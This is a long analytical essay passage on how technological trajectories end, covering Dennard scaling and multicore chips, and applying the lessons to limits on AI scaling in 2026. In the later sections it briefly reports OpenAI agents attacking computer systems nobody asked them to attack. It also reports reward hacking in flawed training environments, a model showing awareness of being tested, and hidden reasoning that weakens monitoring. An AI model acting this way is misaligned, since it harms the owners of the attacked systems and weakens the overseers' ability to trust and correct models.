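**Demand splits.** A jet's extra speed is worth much more on a long flight. An aircraft cruising at 850 km/h saves nearly five hours over 6,000 km compared with one cruising at 500 km/h, but only about 15 minutes over 300 km. Turboprops burned less fuel, and they stayed in use on many short routes for decades after jets had taken over the long ones. Piston engines remained in light and training aircraft. Such niches can also shrink. Frenken and Leydesdorff report that jets were moving into the turboprops'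 short routes by the 1990s.

**Institutions choose another direction.** In Dosi's theory, economic and institutional forces help to select a paradigm, so they can also help to end one. Conflict between employers and workers is one such force. Dosi and Nelson quote Karl Marx's claim that strikes in England regularly led to new machines, such as the self-acting mule, which let mill owners do without rebellious spinners. Governments can also close off a direction. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which removed many of the routes Concorde might have flown. The ban was probably only part of the reason that other manufacturers didn't follow Concorde, which also burned a great deal of fuel.

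Each way of ending has a sign that an observer could look for, but something less serious can often produce the same sign.

| Way of ending | Sign | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Size outgrows form | Enlarging the design makes it worse until engineers rearrange it | The first large version was badly made |
| Another component becomes the bottleneck | Improving the usual component no longer improves the whole | Engineers soon fix the weak component |
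| Gains cost too much | Buyers turn down a better version at its price | Buyers are short of money or waiting for a rival |
| A rival changes the dimensions | Buyers accept worse results on the old measures to get something new | A subsidy makes the rival look attractive |
| Demand splits | The old technology holds on to some uses and loses others | Replacement is slower in some markets |
| Institutions choose another direction | Rules or funding change before performance does | The rules follow a decline that has already begun |

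### How far ahead anyone can see

Dosi and Nelson think that extrapolating a trajectory greatly reduces uncertainty about what a technology is likely to achieve. But they call this "a far cry from any unbiased expectation" of how long the progress will take or what it will cost. The extrapolation also doesn't give the odds that a particular company will succeed, technically or commercially.

Dosi and Nelson use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, while an inventor faces uncertainty, because nobody can list all the outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. Dosi and Nelson say that a trajectory can't turn uncertainty into risk, since people don't know what the world will be like or how they will solve problems they haven't met yet. As evidence, they cite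 studies showing that innovators make systematic errors when they forecast research costs, demand and profits.

In 1946, an engineer could reasonably have expected larger airliners with longer range, and Douglas built them. The engineer could also have estimated from theory roughly the speed at which propellers would fail, but not what would replace them. Engineers developed turboprops, rockets, jets and turbofans, which combine a jet with a large fan. Some European manufacturers, including Vickers and Fokker, chose turboprops for the airliners of the 1950s, while Boeing chose jets.

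Physical limits therefore seem to give the best warning that a trajectory will end, since engineers can sometimes calculate them in advance. Rivals and political decisions are much harder to foresee. Frenken and Leydesdorff accordingly suggest that an industry fully committed to one paradigm should do research on its presumptive anomalies. They add that a company that stays with the old technology after new principles begin to spread usually has to settle for a fairly small niche.

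### Could any ending fit the theory?

With six mechanisms to choose from, a historian can nearly always find one that fits. The end of the piston airliner can be made to fit all six. Larger aircraft needed a new form, propellers became a bottleneck, and turbo-compound engines cost too much for what they added. Jets made speed more important, piston engines survived in light aircraft, and military demand helped to pay for the bombers behind the 707. An account this flexible would have fitted almost any other outcome too. Martinelli concedes that the empirical use of paradigms and trajectories is "still rather subjective".

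Several of these mechanisms operated at once, which is possible because they don't exclude one another. Dosi and colleagues claim that trajectories break mainly when the knowledge base changes. This claim could also be proved wrong, but "mainly" allows exceptions, and they don't predict when a break will come. The prediction that every paradigm must eventually end is even weaker, because no amount of further progress could refute it.

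A testable forecast must specify the technology, the performance variable, the expected mechanism, a deadline and the result that would refute it. For example, an engineer in 1946 might have predicted that no piston airliner would cruise above 650 km/h by 1960, because propellers would waste the extra power. A piston airliner that cruised at 700 km/h by then would have refuted this.

The speed limit alone wouldn't test the mechanism well, since airlines might have stopped buying piston aircraft for some other reason. The engineer would also need to predict how speed responds to power. By the cube law, 10% more power should make an aircraft about 3% faster if its drag area and altitude stay the same. If new airliners kept gaining 3% for each 10% increase in power and airlines still abandoned them, the propeller would be the wrong explanation, and cost or a better rival would be more likely.

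Predicting the end of a paradigm also requires saying which knowledge will lose its value and what engineers will work on instead. New products are a poor guide to when a paradigm changes. The telephone exchanges that Martinelli studied went through seven generations, but only one of the six transitions between them was a change of paradigm.

Even a successful forecast means little on its own, because people predict the end of most technologies sooner or later. A fair test would need a record of all these predictions, including those about technologies that kept improving.

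## The end of Dennard scaling and the turn to multicore chips

A major performance trend in computer chips ended while the technology as a whole kept improving. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. In personal computers, clock speeds rose about thirtyfold in the 1990s, from 33 megahertz to 1 gigahertz, and then nearly stopped rising around 2005. Some people think pretraining ended in the same way in 2024.

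### Dennard's rule

Most chips are made of transistors called MOSFETs. In a MOSFET, current flows through a channel in the silicon when the voltage on a gate passes a threshold. A thin layer of insulation separates the gate from the channel. In the early 1970s a typical channel was about 5 micrometres long. Engineers couldn't shorten the channel alone, because the voltage at one end then began to interfere with the gate's control of the current.

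Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, described a way to shrink transistors without strengthening the electric field inside them. They divided the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulation, by a factor k, and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so dividing both by k leaves it unchanged, and the small transistor behaves much like the large one.

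The other changes follow from these:

1. The current through the transistor falls by k.
2. The gate's capacitance, or the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation. It changes by (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k.
3. The switching delay is capacitance times voltage divided by current. It also changes by 1/k, so the clock can run k times as fast.
4. The power that each transistor uses is voltage times current, which falls by k².
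5. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so power per unit of area doesn't change.

A new generation of chips typically had a k of about 1.4.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths and voltages | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | k | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

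Each generation therefore gave designers twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, on a chip that got no hotter. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors with a k of 5. When they plotted the small transistor's current and voltage on axes shrunk by the same factor, the curves almost matched those of the large one. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because more accurate measurements showed that charge moved about 10% less easily in the small device.

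### Why the voltage stopped falling

The 1974 paper also identified the part of the transistor's behaviour that would not scale. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls:

leakage ∝ 10^(−V/S)

V is the threshold voltage and S is the change in voltage that alters the current tenfold. S depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size. At room temperature it can't be less than about 60 millivolts in an ordinary transistor, and 100 is more typical. The large transistor in the paper had a threshold of about 2 volts, which would in principle reduce the current by a factor of 10²⁰ if S were 100 millivolts. A k of 5 lowers the threshold to 0.4 volts, which would reduce the current by a factor of only 10⁴.

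In principle, one could also lower the temperature by a factor of k, which for a k of 5 would mean running the chip at about −213 °C. Dennard and colleagues rejected this because the cold would also change how easily charge moves, which would disrupt the rest of the scaling rule. They accepted that this behaviour "does not scale as desired" in transistors at room temperature. At the time, leakage mattered mainly for memory chips, which store information as small charges. Dennard and colleagues had nevertheless found what Constant would call a presumptive anomaly, some thirty years before it became a crisis for the industry.

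By about 2005, supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to a little over 1 volt, and processors had more than 100 million transistors, all of them leaking current. Because of this leakage, designers could no longer lower the threshold voltage much. A transistor switches slowly unless its supply voltage is well above the threshold, so supply voltages stopped falling.

The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

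P = C × V² × f

where C is capacitance, V is now the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers keep shrinking transistors and raising the clock speed but leave V alone, C falls by k and f rises by k, so each transistor uses as much power as before. The same area holds k² times as many of them. With a k of 1.4, power per unit of area doubles each generation and is eight times as high after three. Freezing the clock speed helps, but power per unit of area still rises by 40% a generation.

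### Clock speeds level off

Intel had designed its Pentium 4 to reach high clock speeds by dividing the work into many short steps. By 2004 some versions used more than 100 watts. That May, Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor, and Jayhawk, a related server chip. In October it abandoned a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had already delayed, and the line ended at 3.8 GHz. Sutter (2005), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, pointed out that on the earlier trend Intel should have been selling 10 GHz chips by then. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors could reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.

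Clock speed is a technical characteristic, though, and users care about how soon a program finishes. Intel's Core 2 chips of 2006 ran at less than 3 GHz but outperformed the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 because they did more work in each clock cycle. A single processor kept getting faster after 2005, but much more slowly than in the 1990s.

### More cores, and more work for programmers

A core is the part of a processor that runs a program, and a multicore chip has several. Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core using the same power, because a core with a slower clock can also run at a somewhat lower voltage. If clock speed and voltage both fall by 20%, power falls to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and do up to 1.6 times the work. IBM sold a dual-core server chip, the Power4, in 2001, and Intel and AMD brought dual-core chips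 to desktop computers in 2005. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the move to parallel computing to the limits on power.

The "free lunch" in Sutter's title was the speed that unmodified programs used to gain from each new chip. An extra core does nothing for a program written as a single sequence of steps. To use it, programmers have to divide the work between cores, which introduces new kinds of error. Suppose a counter stands at 10 and two cores each add 1 to it at the same moment. Both may read 10 and write 11, so one addition is lost. Such a bug might show up once in a million runs. Sutter called the move to concurrent programs the biggest change in software development since object-oriented programming, a way of organizing code that had become standard in the 1990s.

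Even a well-written program can gain only so much. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had made the argument in 1967. If a share p of a program's work can run in parallel on n cores and the rest has to run in sequence, the program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

For a program that is 95% parallel, 16 cores give 1 / (0.05 + 0.059), or about 9 times the speed.

| Parallel share | 4 cores | 16 cores | 1,000 cores | Upper limit |
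|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 3.5 times | 9.1 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 99.9% | 4.0 times | 15.8 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger computers tend to run bigger problems, and that the parallel part usually grows fastest. A weather forecaster with more cores, for instance, can use a finer grid. Neural networks are an extreme case because almost all their work is matrix multiplication and a larger network adds more of it, so parallel hardware helped them much more than it helped a typical office program.

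### Dark silicon

Adding cores did not solve the power problem either. If power per unit of area keeps rising and cooling doesn't improve, part of the chip, which engineers call dark silicon, has to be off at any given moment.

In *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how much of a chip would have to be powered off and how much faster chips could still become. They combined models of transistors, cores and whole chips, and applied them to a set of common parallel programs. At 22 nanometres, the generation due the following year, 21% of a fixed-size chip would have to be off. At 8 nanometres, more than half would. They expected an average speedup of only 7.9 times by 2024, about a quarter of the 32-fold target, which assumed that performance would double with each of the five generations.

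Measurements on real chips showed the same trend. Within a 3-watt limit, a 40-square-millimetre chip filled with simple arithmetic circuits could run 5% of its area at full speed at 90 nanometres, but only 1.8% at 45 nanometres, two generations later. If the share had halved each generation, it would have fallen to 1.25%, so a few one-off improvements had helped slightly.

Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, disputed the conclusion that designers should leave some cores off. Designers can instead run all the cores more slowly. At a fixed voltage, 100 cores at half speed use about as much switching power as 50 at full speed. The 100 slower cores can get more done, because memory doesn't slow down with them and each core wastes fewer clock cycles waiting for data. Modern processors do something similar when they lower their clock speed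 as more cores become busy.

Chip makers also found ways to ease the limits. Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted on the blog of the chip company Rambus, agreed that Dennard's simple rules were no longer sufficient, but pointed to strained silicon, new insulating materials, metal gates and transistors with gates on several sides. These reduced leakage or made transistors faster, but did not restore Dennard scaling. Companies also accepted more heat in data centres, where Nvidia's GPUs went from using about 230 watts in 2010 to up to 700 watts in 2022.

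The other response was to build specialized chips. Running a general-purpose instruction takes far more energy than the arithmetic it performs. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that adding two integers on a 45-nanometre chip took about 0.1 picojoules, while the full instruction took about 70. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, avoids most of this overhead with a grid of 65,536 simple multipliers that pass numbers directly to one another. Google reported that the chip did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the CPUs and GPUs of its time.

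Specialized circuits are harder to keep busy. *The bright side of dark silicon* (2013) notes that identical cores can share a queue of jobs, whereas a GPU can't take over a job meant for a CPU. But this matters less when part of the chip has to be off anyway. Phone makers put separate circuits for video, photographs and radio signals on their chips, and each can stay off until someone needs it.

The 2011 forecast was therefore a reasonable warning about ordinary programs on chips of fixed size and power. But it is a poor guide to AI chips, because their makers did not keep size and power fixed and could concentrate on one very parallel kind of work.

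Transistors kept getting smaller. A 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million of them, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. The H100 has about seven times the area, so the number per square millimetre rose roughly ninetyfold in 18 years, doubling about every 2.8 years. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rule, chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. That is true if every transistor has to switch at full speed, but Moore's law continued without the rule once designers gave up that requirement.

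The paradigm survived for chip engineers. They still made transistors from silicon and looked for ways to make them smaller, though they now had to treat power as a main constraint. Programmers had to relearn more than the engineers did.

### The same steps in AI

| Step | Processors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| One input stops paying | Higher clock speed, about 2004 | Larger pretraining runs, about 2024 |
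| Reason | Leakage kept the voltage from falling | Gains too small for the cost, and too few chips |
| Developers scale another input | Cores per chip | Reinforcement learning and inference |
| Part of the cost moves | To programmers | To whoever pays for each answer |
| The old trend afterwards | Nearly flat for two decades | Faster than before, from early 2026 |

The first four rows match fairly well. One difference is that programmers had to rewrite a program once to use more cores, whereas people who use a reasoning model don't have to rewrite anything but pay for extra tokens with every question.

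The comparison fails in the last row. It looked sound until the end of 2025, at least for OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and reasoning, and dates the recovery of pretraining to GPT-5.3 in February 2026. The loss then began to fall about seven times faster, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's estimate for METR, while clock speeds have had no comparable acceleration.

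In 2026, gw suggests, OpenAI caught up on two years of delayed progress in a single jump. One could use this to defend the comparison, but it would make the stall an engineering failure that OpenAI later fixed. Intel's engineers couldn't fix leakage that way, because the subthreshold swing, S, has a minimum at any given temperature. Raschka had been saying since 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it’s boring", meaning that reinforcement learning was getting the attention.

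Pretraining also has more inputs that developers can improve separately. Dennard's rule depended so much on voltage that all the gains suffered when it stopped falling, whereas a developer who can't afford a larger training run can still look for better text. To measure how much this helps, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of a leading run, so the figures may not hold at the frontier.

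People who make the popular comparison also tend to confuse the size of a training run with what it achieves. Clock speed is more like training compute than like loss. Core 2 beat the Pentium 4 at a lower clock speed, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The largest pretraining runs may have grown little for a year or two while the models continued to improve. It would be defensible to say of 2025 that pretraining runs stopped growing for a while, but it was wrong to say that pretraining ended in 2024.

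### If pretraining did stall for good

The chip industry shows that one trend can stop for decades without ending the paradigm. But we can't infer much from it about how fast progress would be afterwards, since that depends on what replaces the trend. Ivanov calculates that a cap on language models' pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if closed models behave like open-weight ones, which improved about half as fast when their loss was held fixed. A permanent stall might have a comparable effect. However, the estimate comes from years when developers could also improve pretraining, and they might put more effort into other methods if they couldn't. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects a limit on pretraining to encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

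The gains would probably be uneven too. More cores greatly helped graphics, weather models and neural networks but did little for programs with long chains of dependent steps. The gains from reasoning models have been similarly uneven. On three of the measures that Epoch AI examined, these models improved two to three times as fast as other models, but progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate.

The parallel between multicore chips and reasoning models is looser here. A programmer who knows what share of a program must run in sequence can calculate the maximum speedup from extra cores, but there is no such formula for a reasoning model, because developers can find new ways to check answers. The range of tasks that benefit from reasoning has grown from contest mathematics to include software jobs that take a person more than a day.

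## What could stop AI scaling

Few of the proposed limits on AI scaling are as firm as the one that leakage put on clock speeds. Developers could run short of text, electricity, chips, time or money, but they can often get more or find a way to use less. Governments could also stop developers from scaling, or developers could agree to stop.

### Human text

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They estimated the size of the web, left out low-quality pages, and allowed for the benefit of training a model on the same text several times. They arrived at about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

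The date when text runs out depends on how developers use their compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, so compute could grow nearly 300-fold. But a developer who used 1,900 tokens per parameter, as Meta did for Llama-3 8B, would run out of text at about 2.8 × 10^26 operations.

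Developers have already started to rely on other data. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder recalls that in 2024 Ilya Sutskever called web text the "fossil fuel" of training. Until about 2023, developers could simply collect more web pages, because almost every new page contained something new. But much of the web is menus, error messages and repeated notices. Cleaning one well-known collection reduced it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Laboratories have since turned to carefully chosen text and to practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

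A shortage of text would be a bottleneck in one component, and so far engineers have found ways around it. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, when text was expected to become scarce. But the substitutes for text work best where a program can check the result, so the shortage could still matter for subjects where only people can judge an answer.

### Electricity and chips

An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run about 700,000 of them. In 8.6 months they would do about 6 × 10^27 operations, about 60 times as many as most of the 2026 Claude models needed. A run of 10^29 operations would take about 15 gigawatts for the same length of time, or less with newer chips.

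In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI used power companies' plans and chip makers' capacity to estimate the largest training run possible by 2030. They found that electricity was the tightest limit, allowing about 2 × 10^29 operations if developers spread a run over several sites. Chip supply, limited mainly by advanced packaging and fast memory, would allow about 9 × 10^29. These forecasts are more than two years old, and companies now use many chips to run reasoning models, which leaves fewer for training.

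The tighter limit differs between countries. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei, its main maker of AI chips, makes far fewer than Nvidia. American export controls also restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so their chip shortage is both a bottleneck and, in part, an institutional limit.

### The length of a training run

A developer can also get more computation from the same chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs accounted for about a third of all scaling since 2018.

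This can't continue for long, because a run that takes too long is out of date when it finishes. Suppose that a company has a fixed release date. A run of L years has to start L years earlier, with the chips and algorithms of that time. If these together improve by a factor g each year, the useful computation is proportional to

L × g^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1/ln g. Epoch AI puts the yearly improvement at 3 times for algorithms and 1.35 times for the computation that a dollar buys. That makes g about 4.05 and the best length 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a range of about 6 to 14 months. Training times should reach the limit around May 2027, although any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

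A two-year training run is physically possible, but longer runs eventually cost more than their gains are worth. If training compute is growing fivefold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers added chips faster. The best run length also falls when research speeds up. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, it would be under five months, and shorter runs would then be a sign of rapid progress.

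### Capital

The leading companies can afford a single training run. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and the most expensive runs cost about $500 million. Companies spend far more on experiments, answering users and data centres they must order years ahead, and they need investors to believe revenue will keep rising.

A loss of confidence among investors would be weak evidence that the trajectory was ending, because for it to end, buyers would also have to turn down better models at the price offered. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. But expensive capital could slow scaling even if customers remained satisfied.

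### How long would the next hundredfold take?

Suppose that investors become more cautious and spending on the largest runs grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. A projection needs these assumptions:

1. Training compute for the largest runs now grows fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates.
2. A dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year.
3. The largest run costs $500 million today.
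4. Better algorithms make each operation three times as effective each year.
5. These rates stay constant, except for the change in spending.

In the slower case, spending and computation per dollar each grow by a factor of 1.35 every year, so compute grows by a factor of 1.35², or about 1.8. The number of years to a hundredfold increase is ln 100 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

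| Spending on the largest run | Growth in compute per year | Years to 100 times the compute | Cost of that run | Years to 100 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as now | 5 times | 2.9 | $21 billion | 1.7 |
| Grows as fast as chips get cheaper | 1.8 times | 7.7 | $5 billion | 2.7 |
| Stops growing | 1.35 times | 15.3 | $0.5 billion | 3.3 |

The slowdown would delay the next hundredfold increase in compute by almost five years, from late 2029 to the middle of 2034. But it would delay the next hundredfold increase in *effective* compute, which includes better algorithms, by only about a year. This second estimate depends most on the fourth assumption. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is a factor of 2 to 6 a year, so the increase in effective compute could take anywhere from 1.9 to 3.6 years in the slower case. Progress in algorithms might also slow if companies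 had less compute for experiments.

Physical limits seem less restrictive than economic ones. If the largest training runs today use up to 10^27 operations, a hundredfold increase would take them to 10^29, about half of what Sevilla and colleagues thought the electricity supply could support by 2030. But a $21 billion run would cost about 42 times as much as the most expensive run today.

### Getting more from the same compute

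Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that algorithms already matter more than the size of a training run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up even if runs hardly grow. Jared Kaplan went further, according to 机器之心, and said that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run.

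backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Forum user Vladimir Nesov adds in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. McCandlish admits that he can't see other companies' figures, though he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Anthropic has some interest in looking efficient, but it has also asked for legal thresholds to be lowered to 10^25 operations, which would bring more of its own models under regulation.

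Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. A chip shortage could therefore slow progress even if no single training run came near the limit.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do part of the research, algorithms could improve faster without more researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models.

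METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, the models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated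 research.

Models have become much better at reproducing earlier research, which is more routine than coming up with the ideas behind it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce results in one benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later.

Help with the routine work could still extend the trajectory a long way. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, effective compute would grow a hundredfold in about 1.8 years even with no growth in spending. At today's rates, it takes almost the same time. However, METR measured improvement on tasks, and a doubling there does not necessarily mean that algorithmic progress doubles.

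Other bottlenecks could appear. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman says a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive. The weakest skill, often judgement or self-checking, limits the gains from the others. Pachocki is more optimistic. According to Lorica, he thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

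### Proposals to slow down

The people who run the leading laboratories have also proposed limits. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by agreements among companies in democratic countries and then between governments worldwide.

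In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. Amodei still thinks stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic also said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which is short compared with any delay in the projection.

Pachocki proposed a more specific measure: developers would agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. The passage Davidmanheim quotes predicts further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. Models would reach 0.70 in two or three months at METR's estimate of the 2026 pace, or in about eight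 months at the slower average pace since GPT-3.5. Pachocki did not say that the first limit should be at 0.70, but developers would have to agree quickly for a limit at that level to have an effect.

Kaplan thinks a cap on loss would have serious drawbacks. Developers could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, pretraining a smaller model and training it much harder afterwards. They could even include next-token prediction in that later stage. The cap would also have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, although o3 is more capable. Ivanov's estimate suggests the cap would at most halve the pace of progress.

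Kaplan also argues that the shift could make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score. Among four Anthropic models of the same generation, those with stronger pretraining behaved better. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Stronger pretraining also lets models do more without writing down their reasoning, and that risk is a large part of why Pachocki wants the limit.

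Loss would also be easy to manipulate. A developer could change the end of a training schedule to make the loss look worse, with little effect on the finished product. Companies also split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's tokens are shorter, which makes its loss per token look lower, although a regulator could correct for that.

A cap on training compute would avoid some of these problems, but it has a similar weakness. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around larger pretraining runs would fit less well once companies turned to reasoning. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* adds that different kinds of training turn compute into ability at different rates. A limit of 10^26 operations would miss frontier models if they needed less compute than that. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post objects to capability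 limits in general because algorithms would keep improving while a limit was in place, and progress could then jump when it ended.

An agreement also needs companies to trust one another. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to accept the same rules. Karpf asks why the industry should set its own pace at all, especially at the suggestion of the company currently ahead.

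In Dosi's terms, these proposals would be an institutional ending, but they would probably end only a performance trend. A limit on loss would make one direction less rewarding, and engineers would apply the same knowledge in another. To stop the trajectory itself, a limit would have to cover every kind of training as well as research on algorithms.

### World models and other rivals

A different method could also replace the current one before any input runs out. The leading candidate is the world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. A robot could use one to compare several movements before making any.

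Yann LeCun argues that text is too narrow a source of knowledge, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on that idea. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, even though the child can't yet read. Learning from video would also relieve the shortage of text.

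LeCun's design predicts a compressed description of what comes next in a video instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it in new surroundings picked up and moved unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. Two Google DeepMind systems from the same year use world models differently. Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can explore for a few minutes before the scenes lose consistency. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game *Minecraft* by practising inside its own world model, but succeeded in only a small share of attempts.

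These results are promising for robots and games, but none of the systems could do the general work that language models do. Like language models, the systems are large neural networks that learn by prediction from huge amounts of data. If they became the dominant approach, developers would look for video and robot recordings before text, and would judge a model by how well it planned actions. Most of what engineers know about training deep networks would remain useful, so the change would probably be a new direction within deep learning.

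Language models might also absorb competing approaches. Vedder expects robot learning to adopt the language-model recipe, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulators. World models should have their greatest advantage in robotics, so the recipe's success there would considerably weaken the case for them.

In Patel's discussion, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, raises the more general possibility that the Transformer with reinforcement learning may be far from the best learner that could run on a chip. Even a great many automated researchers working in parallel might then make slow progress if they kept improving that recipe. Dosi's theory predicts that researchers working within a paradigm will overlook alternatives to it, and this would apply to automated researchers as well as human ones if developers trained them to value the same kinds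 of improvement.
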